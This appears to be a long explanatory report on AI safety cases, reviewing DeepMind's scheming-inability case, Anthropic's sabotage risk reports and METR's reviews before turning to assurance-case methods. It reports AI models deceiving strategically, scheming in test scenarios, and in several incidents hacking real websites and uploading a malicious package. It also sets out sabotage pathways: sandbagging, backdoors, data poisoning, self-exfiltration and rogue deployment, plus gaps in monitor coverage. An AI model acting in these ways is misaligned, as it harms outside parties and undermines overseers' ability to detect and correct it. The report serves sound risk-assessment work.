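The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. Phuong explained the intended top-level claim before the project started, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers could therefore say that the published paper contained no hazard log, no target for acceptable risk and no description of oversight, but they could not conclude that DeepMind had none of these. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked more closely with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports.

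The reviewers also could not tell whether Google had used the safety case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision and said so. If the safety case was only a research paper, a missing hazard log is a minor failing.

There is evidence for both interpretations. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* called its capability levels for misalignment exploratory and "intended for illustration only". But the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short public summary of the model and its tests, cited the safety case.

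Google used the same reasoning for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. In November 2025, it reported that the model had solved 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Outside testers had found a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google concluded that this tendency was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model lacked enough stealth and awareness. It still did not set formal criteria for accepting the risk based on these tests.

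Google gave the reasoning a formal role in April 2026, ten days before the date on the review. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a level of stealth and awareness above which misalignment risks may begin to arise. A model that reaches neither this level nor any other in the framework counts as an acceptable risk. Once a model reaches the stealth and awareness level, Google will periodically assess the risk from misalignment, including from internal use, and add safeguards if necessary. The reviewers' objections to the first premise therefore matter more now than when DeepMind published the safety case. If a model can cause severe harm without reaching that level, the framework could treat it as an acceptable risk too soon.

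### What the formal method added

The reviewers' notes from their first reading cast some doubt on how much the later steps contributed. Barrett and colleagues say that once they had pooled these notes, many of the problems they later developed were already evident. They could also tell by then that the safety case was incomplete. They write that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected it early and asked for the missing information.

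The method may still have been useful, because the reviewers had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before and already knew what to look for. Reviewers with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety work found more problems in the first reading, which suggests that subject knowledge also mattered. Nobody reviewed the same safety case without the training, so the effects of training and experience are hard to separate.

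The later steps produced some findings that would be hard to get from one reading. Examining each of the eleven awareness challenges showed that nine were alike, and reading the cited papers showed that they did not support the claim about expert consensus. The formal weighing of evidence was less successful. The two people who did it found the exercise valuable but its results not directly useful.

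The structured work also lost some good points. At the end of the project, the reviewers went back to their first notes and found four significant doubts that they had never developed:

- DeepMind asked whether the model could scheme, not how likely it was to try.
- It treated scheming as something that a model either can or cannot do, although a model might be able to do it partially.
- A model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
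- DeepMind called its argument an inability argument but relied on human oversight, which belongs in an argument about control.

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a study by other researchers, reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8 per cent when the program running the simulations was set up to provoke them. These rates don't measure whether a model could misbehave without being caught, but they make it harder to base a safety case on the assumption that a capable model would never try.

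The list of 20 defeaters, or doubts about individual parts of the argument, shows more clearly what the external reviewers added. DeepMind had already published ten of them, all about either the comparison with human employees or the quality of the tests. Of the reviewers' ten new ones, five concern what the model's surroundings could supply, such as information, access, memory and tools. DeepMind's researchers had been frank about weaknesses in the claims they made, but the reviewers were more likely to question what those claims left out.

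The reviewers had their own biases. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, which helps counter the authors' confirmation bias but does not produce a balanced verdict. Bloomfield also helped develop Assurance 2.0, so he had an interest in showing that it worked. The reviewers' list of pathways is no more certain to be complete than DeepMind's. They name several further risks that they did not have time to analyse, including that many copies of a model, each with limited access, could act together and have broad access between them.

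## AI risk reports organised by threat model and pathway

Google DeepMind's safety case covered only one kind of risk, scheming. Many developers choose which risks to argue about earlier, in a safety framework, which is a policy that lists the severe risks the company will assess before releasing a model. If a risk fits none of the framework's categories, nobody writes a claim about it. Anthropic also divides its categories into risk pathways, and has published several reports organised this way since October 2025. Comparing them shows which risks the company added or dropped, and how it argued that covering the rest was enough.

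### Categories as a first filter

DeepMind's researchers have a longer list of risks than Google's framework does. *Risk Areas*, a summary of the paper they published in April 2025, describes four areas:

- *Misuse*: a user instructs the AI to cause harm.
- *Misalignment*: the AI does something that it knows its developer did not intend.
- *Mistakes*: the AI causes harm without realizing it.
- *Structural risks*: many agents interact and cause harm, although no single one is at fault.

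Google's framework concentrates on misuse and misalignment, where the user or the AI is an adversary, rather than on mistakes and structural risks, which involve no adversary. DeepMind's external reviewers imagined a coding assistant that makes plausible but disastrous changes to an online service. The framework could therefore treat such an assistant as acceptable. Google may catch these mistakes through ordinary product testing, but someone who read only the argument about severe harm would not learn whether it had.

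Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four categories of risk: sabotage by an AI model, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from new weapons low, with substantial uncertainty, and the other three risks very low.

Anthropic explained some of its exclusions. It used to group radiological and nuclear weapons with chemical and biological ones, but now leaves them out. An attacker's main difficulty with radiological and nuclear weapons is getting the materials, so a model that supplies knowledge makes less difference. Between chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives priority to diseases that could cause a pandemic, because a chemical attacker would probably need many separate attacks to do as much damage, and the early ones would give some warning.

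Anthropic's *Risk Report* does not give cyberattacks or harmful manipulation their own category, although the EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to examine both. Anthropic says it will respond in separate documents when regulators ask for more than the report covers.

### Nine pathways to sabotage

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the company might later have under its own policy. The report covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning misaligned actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excluded harm in which people's bad intentions play a central part, as well as everyday misalignment, such as flattering users or writing code that cheats on a test.

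The argument has two layers. Anthropic (2025) first makes three general claims about Opus 4. The model is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, it cannot reliably hide what it is doing on complex tasks, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next. Anthropic then considers nine pathways, and rates how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be:

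| Pathway | What the model would do | How often | How difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Do safety research slightly badly, again and again | High | Low |
| Targeted sabotage | Tamper with a few important safety experiments | Low | High |
| Backdoors | Hide weaknesses in code for later models to use | Low | High |
| Data poisoning | Corrupt the data that trains its successors | Moderate | Moderate |
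| Leaks | Put the company's secrets on the internet | Low | Low |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy itself to an outside server and keep running | Low | High |
| Rogue deployment | Run unmonitored on Anthropic's own computers | Moderate | High |
| Other AI developers | Sabotage research at another company | Varied | Varied |
| Governments | Slant the information that reaches officials | High | Moderate |

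The ratings indicate how much the general claims help. A model without lasting goals is unlikely to do poor work on purpose often enough to hold back safety research. An unreliable model that tries to copy itself to an outside server will probably fail where somebody can see it. Leaks are the only pathway that needs neither persistence nor skill, so the general claims help least against them.

Anthropic ran a small experiment on leaks, with 11 scenarios in which the model found documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. It ran each scenario 10 times and saw no leaks. By the formula used earlier for test driving, 110 independent runs without a leak would still be consistent with a leak rate of nearly 3 per cent, and repeated runs of one scenario are not fully independent. Anthropic called leaks the least well mitigated pathway and the most likely to lead to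 a significant incident, but it expected a leak to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways.

### What changed by February 2026

Four months later, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 dropped the leaks pathway and kept the other eight. That part of the report gives no reason for the change. The most likely explanation is the earlier judgment that a leak would contribute little to a catastrophe. The pathway also assumed that damage to Anthropic makes the world less safe, which is debatable. Either would be a fair reason to drop leaks from a list about catastrophes. But leaks were the pathway Anthropic had been least able to rule out, and the only one that required just a few simple actions.

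Setting out each pathway separately has an advantage, because readers can see where the argument became weaker. Anthropic grades each reason for reassurance as strong, moderate or weak, and several grades fell between the two reports:

| Pathway | Reason for reassurance | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Safety research depends little on AI | Moderate | Weak |
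| Self-exfiltration | Anthropic would probably detect it | Strong | Moderate |
| Self-exfiltration | Security around the model's files | Moderate | Weak |
| Governments | Officials make limited use of models | Strong | Moderate |
| Governments | Somebody would notice slanted advice | Moderate | Weak |

In October, Anthropic thought sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time a particular experiment took. By February, it had changed "triple" to "quadruple", but the overall risk rating stayed at "very low but not negligible". Keeping the rating may be correct, because the February report also contained new arguments, such as how training shapes a model's goals. But Anthropic gives no rule for combining verbal grades, so a reader cannot work out how many grades would have to fall before the rating changed.

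### Honest mistakes

In February, Anthropic defined sabotage more broadly than in the pilot. The definition included an AI altering the results of safety research "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". Anthropic also listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause.

All eight pathways, however, describe a model acting on purpose, so they leave out mistakes. Much of the reassurance comes from evidence that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goals, but a model without such goals can still ruin an experiment by mislabelling the data. Code review and monitoring would catch some such errors, but Anthropic made no separate argument that they would catch enough.

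Anthropic's next full report, in August 2026, removed the omission by narrowing the claim. The definition quoted in the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* no longer mentions inadvertent harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the August report explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes.

Mowshowitz thinks this exclusion is unwise and cites an example from Nate Soares, who writes about AI risk. An AI might be careless when it starts other AI agents, which could then pursue goals that nobody intended. A mere mistake by the first AI would then have led to misalignment.

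Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, also stated some claims too broadly. Three days after the April publication date, Anthropic clarified that some paragraphs concerned only failures similar to those it had identified in this model, not all future alignment risks. It also clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

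### Three arguments that the list is enough

Anthropic has not claimed to have thought of every risk. In both its October and February reports, it wrote that it did not believe the space of such risks was "deeply understood". The claim it made instead changed from one report to the next.

In October, Anthropic called its nine pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each of them would give fairly high confidence about catastrophic risk overall. It expressly declined to argue that the list was sufficient, but argued that its evidence would largely address any severe form of sabotage, listed or not. This works like a property-based argument, because if Opus 4 cannot carry out any long, secret plan, it does not matter which plans the list leaves out. However, the argument provides little assurance about harm that needs no plan.

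The February version of the claim is that the eight pathways, together with others "addressed by similar mitigations", cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. This is hard to test because an unlisted pathway counts as covered if the existing safeguards work on it, so only pathways that the safeguards miss are left out. To know that these make up a small share of the risk, Anthropic would need to estimate the danger from things its safeguards were not built for, and it gives no such estimate alongside the claim.

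By August, unlisted pathways had a term of their own. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic considers all the catastrophic harm to be expected from misalignment in Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. In simplified form, it divides this into three:

total risk = listed + unlisted + engineered

The first two terms cover unintended misalignment. "Listed" is the harm it could cause through the eight pathways, and "unlisted" is the harm it could cause in any other way. "Engineered" covers misalignment that a person or another AI created deliberately. The "unlisted" term plays the same role as r0 in the infusion pump inequality. Giving it a separate claim is an improvement because a reviewer can ask what supports that claim.

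Critics found little support for this claim. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic's support is essentially that it tried its best to think of pathways. Mowshowitz calls the list useful and necessary but not sufficient for the role Anthropic gives it. If Anthropic designed its safeguards with these eight pathways in mind, their success against the eight is weak evidence of how they would handle a ninth. A fairer test would use pathways the designers had not considered.

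Anthropic also splits the listed risk into parts, according to whether the misalignment is already known and how widely it appears. It treats each part as a product:

probability of misalignment × expected harm × share of harm not prevented

Suppose, with invented figures, that some dangerous form of misalignment has a 1 per cent chance of existing, and that safeguards would fail to prevent 10 per cent of the harm. Multiplying these gives 0.1 per cent. But both figures depend on Anthropic's claim that its models have no strong ability to act covertly. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that this claim is false, and that the two figures would then be 20 and 90 per cent. The average across both cases rises tenfold, to about 1 per cent. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic notes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

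### METR's reviews

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the pilot report, answered written questions and let METR interview employees.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. One row in its tables covers completeness, the claim that low risk on all nine pathways indicates low sabotage risk overall. METR marked this "Agree" and rated both the reasoning and the information as sufficient, which by its definitions means it found at most minor problems. The table gives no reasons, and most of the discussion after it covers points on which METR disagreed. METR accepted the same step in its second review.

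One disagreement affects how completely the argument covers possible pathways. METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory do a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not reveal, though it considered this unlikely. Anthropic's answer to unlisted pathways depended partly on the claim that the model could not hide complex plans. That claim covers fewer of these pathways the more a model can do without visible reasoning.

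In May 2026, METR found a clearer gap, in the argument about automated research. Anthropic had rated this risk very low in February because Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate research. METR objected that the argument did not account for AI greatly accelerating research without fully automating it.

Anthropic's own wording supports the objection. Its recommendations for the industry apply to models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, but its evidence mainly concerned whether the model could replace researchers:

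- On one internal set of research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic had chosen 0.6 as the score below which it could rule out equivalence to a junior researcher.
- Anthropic also surveyed 16 of its technical staff. None thought the model was likely to become a replacement for a junior researcher within three months.
- Survey estimates of how much the model increased productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent. The median was 100 per cent, or a doubling.

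AI can greatly speed up research that still depends on people. Suppose a project needs 100 days of work and an AI can do 90 of them in one day. People still have to do the other ten, so the AI hasn't fully automated the project, but the project takes 11 days instead of 100. According to a comment under the LessWrong post, by August Anthropic's policy defined the threshold as progress at twice the rate before AI assistance. That definition would cover this kind of speedup.

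METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined the August argument about misalignment. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

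Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. If METR is right, the main support for the rating will weaken as the models improve, and Anthropic may not notice when the rating stops being true.

### Models that broke into real systems

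In the summer of 2026, it emerged that AI models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. After failures at OpenAI led to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic searched its own past records. Mowshowitz reports that in one evaluation Anthropic's AI had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, and that it hacked real websites in three incidents.

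By September the number of incidents had risen to four, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it.

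None of the eight pathways describes these incidents. The malicious package looks a little like a backdoor, but the model was pursuing its test task, not helping a later model. Hacking a website differs from self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to an outside server. The definition of the threat does not fit either, because it covers a model that tampers with the systems of the organisation it works in, and these systems belonged to outsiders. Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic still had no core threat model for cyberattacks.

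The incidents, a few hacked websites, also fell far short of a catastrophe. In February, Anthropic gave priority to sabotage that could greatly increase the chance of a global catastrophe, for example by half or more. The incidents are therefore outside the scope of the claim, so the argument did not need to cover them.

They still damaged the argument, because they were evidence about safeguards that many of the pathways rely on. Part of the August case is a chain of four claims: a model that took harmful actions would probably do so several times, some of these actions would happen where Anthropic was monitoring, Anthropic would detect at least one, and Anthropic would then prevent the harm.

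In February, an automatic monitor checked at least a 10 per cent sample of most users' prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 10 per cent chance of being sampled, the chance of sampling at least one would be 88 per cent, but it would be zero if all 20 happened somewhere without a monitor. Anthropic had already acknowledged that its automatic monitors did not cover every internal use. Mowshowitz argues that a company that did not notice its models' internet access until it went looking cannot be sure of noticing other misbehaviour.

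In the pilot report, Anthropic wrote that its evidence gave less protection against one-off actions than against long, secret plans. The intrusions were more like one-off actions. Leaks, the pathway most similar to them in this respect, was already no longer on the list.

Anthropic had also listed events that would make it doubt the February conclusions. One was an unexpected and egregiously misaligned action by a model that had already gone through an alignment audit. But the action counted only if it could substantially raise the risk from a listed pathway. An unexpected action outside the listed pathways would not count, even though it would be the best evidence that the list was incomplete.

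The incidents did affect the overall rating. In April, Anthropic had called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

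According to Mowshowitz, the claims about the eight pathways still implied a very low risk, but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The LessWrong post similarly reports that the Hugging Face incident made Anthropic less confident that severe, widespread misalignment would be hard to produce by accident and easy to detect. The UK's AI Security Institute had also reported a further incident involving Mythos 5, and Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts.

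### The case for a short list

Anthropic argues that close attention to a few threats is more likely to produce robust safeguards than a thin analysis of many. Some of those safeguards should also help against other threats. The *Risk Report* leaves out cyberattacks, self-harm, sycophancy and the effects of AI on jobs, but the company studies these elsewhere.

Anthropic chooses threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, give AI a clear role, and involve scenarios that hold up when compared with history. It also considers how little warning a threat would give. Comparing expected deaths supports a focus on catastrophes. In a hypothetical example, a disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, compared with 10 for an accident with a 1 in 10 chance of killing 100 people.

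A short list also makes outside review easier. METR could give a separate verdict on each of nine pathways because Anthropic had explained its reasoning for each one. A list of fifty threats with a paragraph on each would have given METR much less to check.

METR's own *Frontier Risk Report* also excludes indirect undermining of human control. That exclusion may cover the growing over-reliance on AI that worried the reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case. Reviews cannot make up for developers' omissions if the reviewers leave out similar risks.

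The problem with Anthropic's criteria is that someone has to estimate how likely and damaging a threat is before deciding whether to analyse it. The criteria also compare threats with history, which counts against new dangers, although Anthropic makes an exception when it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Mowshowitz worries that people will come to treat the chosen threats as the only ones that matter. A developer can reduce that risk by revising its list when something unexpected happens. In August, Anthropic raised its rating but kept the same eight pathways.

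## Checking whether the parts support the whole claim

METR accepted Anthropic's claim that low risk on nine pathways meant low risk overall, but gave no reasons in its published table. A reviewer can test a step like this without knowing of any missing pathway, by supposing that every smaller claim is true and asking whether the larger claim could still be false.

A small robot that delivers parcels along city pavements serves as an example here. Its figures are invented.

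### Comparing the top-level claim with its support

Before looking at the steps, a reviewer needs to know exactly what the authors are claiming. Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield (2015), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks*, write a claim as P(X, C, E), meaning that system X has property P in configuration C and environment E. Filling in these four parts twice, once from the claim and once from the evidence, shows where they differ:

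| Part | What the claim covers | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Nobody suffers a serious injury | The robot did not hit anyone |
| System | The robot that customers will buy | A prototype |
| Configuration | Any load up to 20 kg | No load |
| Environment | City pavements all year | Dry pavements on summer days |

In every row, the claim is broader than its support. The authors can gather more evidence, narrow the claim or argue that the difference doesn't matter. It might matter for the robot, for example, because a heavy load could lengthen its stopping distance. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that a claim's wording can also be broader than its apparent purpose.

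Vague wording can make a claim look better supported than it is. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) discusses the claim that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts its failures. The claim needs to be that the system passed N tests in a row and that testers saw no other failures.

The evidence also has to distinguish between a true claim and a false one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several measures of this, including the following, where e is the evidence and c is the claim:

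(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Suppose the robot completes 200 trips on almost empty pavements without hitting anyone. A robot that detects people reliably might have a 99 per cent chance of doing this, and one that does not might have a 97 per cent chance. The measure is then about 0.01, so the trips are nearly worthless as evidence. If the chances on crowded pavements were 90 and 10 per cent respectively, the measure would be 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer words such as "low" and "high" to numbers, but the comparison is the same.

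### The side-warrant for each kind of division

The building blocks that Bloomfield and Netkachova derived from real safety cases include one for decomposition. Netkachova and her co-authors give its side-warrant in a general form:

X = X1 + X2 + … + Xn, and if P(X1), P(X2), …, P(Xn) all hold, then P(X) holds.

The first half requires the parts to make up the whole. The second half requires the property to carry over from the parts to the whole, and only some properties do. A robot contains no lead if none of its parts do, but it could weigh 50 kg even if no part weighs more than 5 kg.

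Authors can divide a claim in many ways, and each needs a different version of the side-warrant:

| Division by | Claims about the robot | What the side-warrant must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The motor, brakes and battery are each safe | There are no other parts, and the parts do no harm in combination |
| Function | It steers, stops and unlocks safely | It does nothing else that matters, and its functions do not conflict |
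| Attribute | Its software is accurate, fast and secure | No other attribute affects safety, and the three hold at the same time |
| Time | It is safe when new, in use and after repair | The periods leave no gap, and damage does not build up between them |
| Environment | It is safe on pavements and at crossings | It will go nowhere else, and it can move safely between the two |
| Hazard | Collisions and battery fires are under control | There are no other hazards, and controlling one does not cause another |

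An argument about backup components can easily leave out a part that the whole claim needs. Suppose the robot has two brake controllers and either one can stop it. Showing that the robot is safe when only the first works and when only the second works leaves out the case where both work. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, add a third claim, that the system is safe when both components work, because they might interfere with each other.

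A standard way of dividing claims could make gaps less likely. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) think Assurance 2.0 lacks one, so they propose their own in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. They divide a self-driving car's development into requirements, testing and the period after release, and then into smaller steps. For each step, they consider six factors taken from manufacturing: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment.

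This gives authors a useful set of prompts, but it cannot show on its own that a safety case is complete. An author can write something under "environment" without thinking of snow. If a camera fails only in low sun, the problem involves both the machine and the environment, and the people working on each may leave it to the other group.

### Moving doubt into the open

Under Assurance 2.0, steps should be deductive, meaning the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims and the side-warrant are true. Many safety cases use inductive steps, in which the smaller claims only make the larger one likely. A reviewer can then accept every smaller claim and still doubt the larger one, and the diagram doesn't show why.

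Bloomfield and Rushby write that with deductive steps, "doubts have nowhere to hide". For example, the step from "we have controlled collisions and battery fires" to "the robot is safe" becomes deductive if the safety argument includes the premise that the robot can't injure people in any other way. Adding the premise doesn't make the conclusion more likely, but the premise is now a claim that needs evidence, and a reviewer can attack it directly.

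Authors will not have that evidence early in a project. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a placeholder premise, "something missing here", with no evidence beneath it, and giving it an artificially low confidence, such as 1 per cent, to show where work is most needed. If the robot's argument has three independent claims at 95 per cent confidence each, the product of their confidences is about 86 per cent. Including the placeholder reduces it to less than 1 per cent.

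Authors may write the premise and never check whether it is true. A step can be deductive even if its premise is false. Software can check that the claims fit together, but people have to judge whether the premises are true. The software that Bloomfield and his co-authors describe treats every step as sound until someone objects to it, so a diagram without objections may have been reviewed thoroughly or not at all.

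### Kinds of defeater

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, sort defeaters by what they attack. Weinstock also wrote the infusion pump example. For the robot, the three kinds might be:

- *Rebutting*, against a claim. The authors claim that the robot stops for people, but it failed to stop for a child in a costume.
- *Undermining*, against evidence. The test report shows no collisions, but the person keeping the log left early.
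- *Undercutting*, against an inference. The log is accurate and the robot hit nobody, but the pavements were empty.

A missing side-warrant calls for an undercutting defeater, which challenges the step from the smaller claims to the whole claim, because the smaller claims may all be true. Bloomfield and Rushby use the terms a little differently and also apply "undercutting" to evidence that is too weak.

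### Recording a doubt and settling it

A defeater can begin as a vague doubt, such as "I think there's something missing here". In Assurance 2.0, the reviewer attaches it to the part of the argument that seems wrong. Until someone investigates it, the software treats that part and every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim, as unsupported.

An investigation can end in three ways:

1. The reviewer refutes the defeater by showing that it is false or does not matter.
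2. The defeater turns out to be right, so the authors change the argument, the system or both. They then mark it as addressed.
3. The authors accept the problem as a residual risk and explain why it is small enough.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* that a finished safety case can leave a defeater unrefuted only if it is accepted as a residual risk, and that any remaining risk must be negligible. Of the ways to deal with a defeater, accepting it as a residual risk is the easiest to abuse, because the people writing the case can call a risk negligible without having measured it, as happened with hazard H73 in the Nimrod safety case.

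Bloomfield and his co-authors give the example of an argument that a new electric light is OK because its bulb, switch and wiring are each OK. A reviewer attaches a defeater to the side-warrant, objecting that this is not enough because any of the three parts could soon fail. The list of parts was complete, but "OK" had meant only "working now". Whoever wrote the argument therefore has to specify in the top-level claim how long the light should last, and add a branch about the future.

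The reasons for a decision are easy to lose. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for recording a defeater. The criteria include who raised it and with what expertise, which version of the system it concerned, the reasons for accepting or dismissing it, what risk remains and what should prompt another look. The team tried the cards on two systems but has not yet tested whether the cards help reviewers.

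For the robot, a useful card might record that the authors dismissed a doubt about ice because the robot would operate only in summer. If the company later extended the service into winter, someone could find the card and reconsider the doubt.

### Three hazards of a delivery robot

Suppose the manufacturer claims that the robot will not seriously injure anyone on its route. It divides the claim by hazard and supports it with three claims about controls:

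- *Collision.* If someone comes within a metre, the robot stops, and it waits at least three seconds before moving again.
- *Traffic.* The robot starts to cross a road only when the signal leaves enough time to reach the other side at its normal speed.
- *Fire.* If the battery overheats, the robot cuts the power before a fire can start.

Tests support all three claims, but the argument has no side-warrant. The reviewer writes down the one it needs, which is that the robot can cause serious injury only through these hazards and that no control for one hazard causes another.

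The second half suggests a defeater, "unless a control for one hazard causes another". To investigate it, the reviewer asks whether each control could cause either of the other two hazards, which makes six questions. One is whether stopping for people could leave the robot in traffic.

The robot could still be in the road when the traffic starts to move. It needs 8 seconds to cross, and the signal gives it 12. But if two people walk close to it at different moments, it stops twice for at least three seconds each time, and the crossing takes at least 14 seconds. Asking the same question about the fire control reveals another problem, because a robot that cuts its power halfway across cannot leave the road at all.

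All three claims are still true. The manufacturer tested the crossing without people nearby and tested stopping for people on a pavement, so neither set of tests would have revealed the problem. The manufacturer could confirm the problem by having two people walk beside the robot on a closed crossing.

It could then let the robot creep forward near people while it is in the road. But this changes the collision control, so some of the earlier collision tests no longer apply. The reviewer should mark the defeater as addressed only after new tests of both controls together.

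The work this check requires grows quickly. With n hazards and one control for each, there are n(n − 1) questions, or 380 for 20 hazards. The check also considers only one control's effect on one other hazard at a time, so it would miss problems that need three things to happen at once.

### Arguing by eliminating doubts

In eliminative argumentation, authors build the whole argument out of doubts. They ask why a claim might be false and become more confident in it as they rule out the reasons. A successful test raises their confidence only if it removes a particular doubt.

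Goodenough and his co-authors apply this to the keypad of a medical device. One claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. The evidence is that a design review found no ambiguity and logs recorded no user errors. The authors raise six doubts about this evidence and consider four of them eliminated, including the possibility that the reviewers looked at an old design. The two remaining doubts are whether the users and the conditions in the trial were typical.

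They write the result as 4|6, read "four out of six", which is a count and not a probability. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the method does not define how much confidence should rise as each doubt is removed.

The count also looks better when authors think of fewer doubts. If nobody had thought of the last two doubts about the keypad, the count would have been 4|4, with the same keypad and the same evidence. Goodenough and his co-authors advise readers to pay more attention to the remaining doubts than to the total, but this doesn't solve the problem, because doubts that nobody thought of wouldn't be listed as remaining either. Slides by NCC Group (2024) recommend valuing the coverage, significance and diversity of the doubts, or "defeaters".

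The best measured result for the method is BlackBerry QNX's 2018 safety case, which revealed more than 20 problems that earlier cases had missed. Hobbs adds that the engineers eliminated most of the doubts they raised. One they could not eliminate was whether customers received regular reports of safety-related bugs on time, and sometimes customers did not. The company also stopped preparing a second argument in the form of a Bayesian network, which saved a lot of work.

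Hobbs does not give the total number of doubts, so readers cannot calculate how many false alarms the engineers investigated for each real problem. He also says ordinary audits could have found all the examples he describes, although they had not.

### Building a counter-case

A counter-case is a structured argument that the top-level claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the job to a separate team, which may think of objections that the authors would not. The team can start from the original argument and turn it around:

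1. Write the opposite of the top-level claim, such as "the robot will seriously injure someone on its route".
2. Turn each supporting claim into a possible reason, such as "the robot fails to stop for someone".
3. Add reasons that come from outside the argument, including combinations of the original claims.
4. Look for evidence for the most plausible reasons, and let the authors respond.

The counter-case needs only one well-supported reason, because the original argument depends on all its claims being true. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to computer security, where an attacker needs to find only one way in. They warn that a team working entirely independently might raise objections unrelated to the original argument. But its independence could also help it find a risk that the original structure leaves out.

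A team that finds a gap in the safety case can reasonably conclude that the authors have not justified their claim, but the gap does not prove that the system is dangerous. If three controls together would make the robot safe, it could still be safe with one missing, because it might travel too slowly to hurt anyone. Bloomfield and his co-authors warn against treating a gap as proof of danger, an error logicians call denying the antecedent. To argue that the robot will injure someone, the team needs evidence of a way this could happen.

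### Language models as a source of doubts

Writing defeaters takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried using language models. Viger and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, generated 171 defeaters for two industrial safety cases. One case, with 317 elements, covered a car's adaptive cruise control. The other, with 506, covered the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN.

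Two safety experts scored each defeater on what was wrong, where in the argument the problem was, and why it mattered. Each of these scored 0 if it was missing or unsuitable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One of the better defeaters was that the collider's argument relied entirely on one monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses. A weaker one was that a radar and machine learning system was uncertain because nobody had analysed its inner workings, with no mention of which claim this affected.

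Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed the scores. On why the flaw mattered, each expert gave the top score to between 67 and 73 per cent of the defeaters in each case. But the experts often chose different ones:

| Safety case | What was wrong | Where it was | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
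| Collider protection | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

These numbers are values of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For cruise control, the experts' scores for why the flaw mattered matched on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56 per cent. Chance alone would have produced about 57 per cent agreement, because both experts gave mostly top scores. A company that relied on one expert to filter the defeaters might therefore discard some that another expert would have kept.

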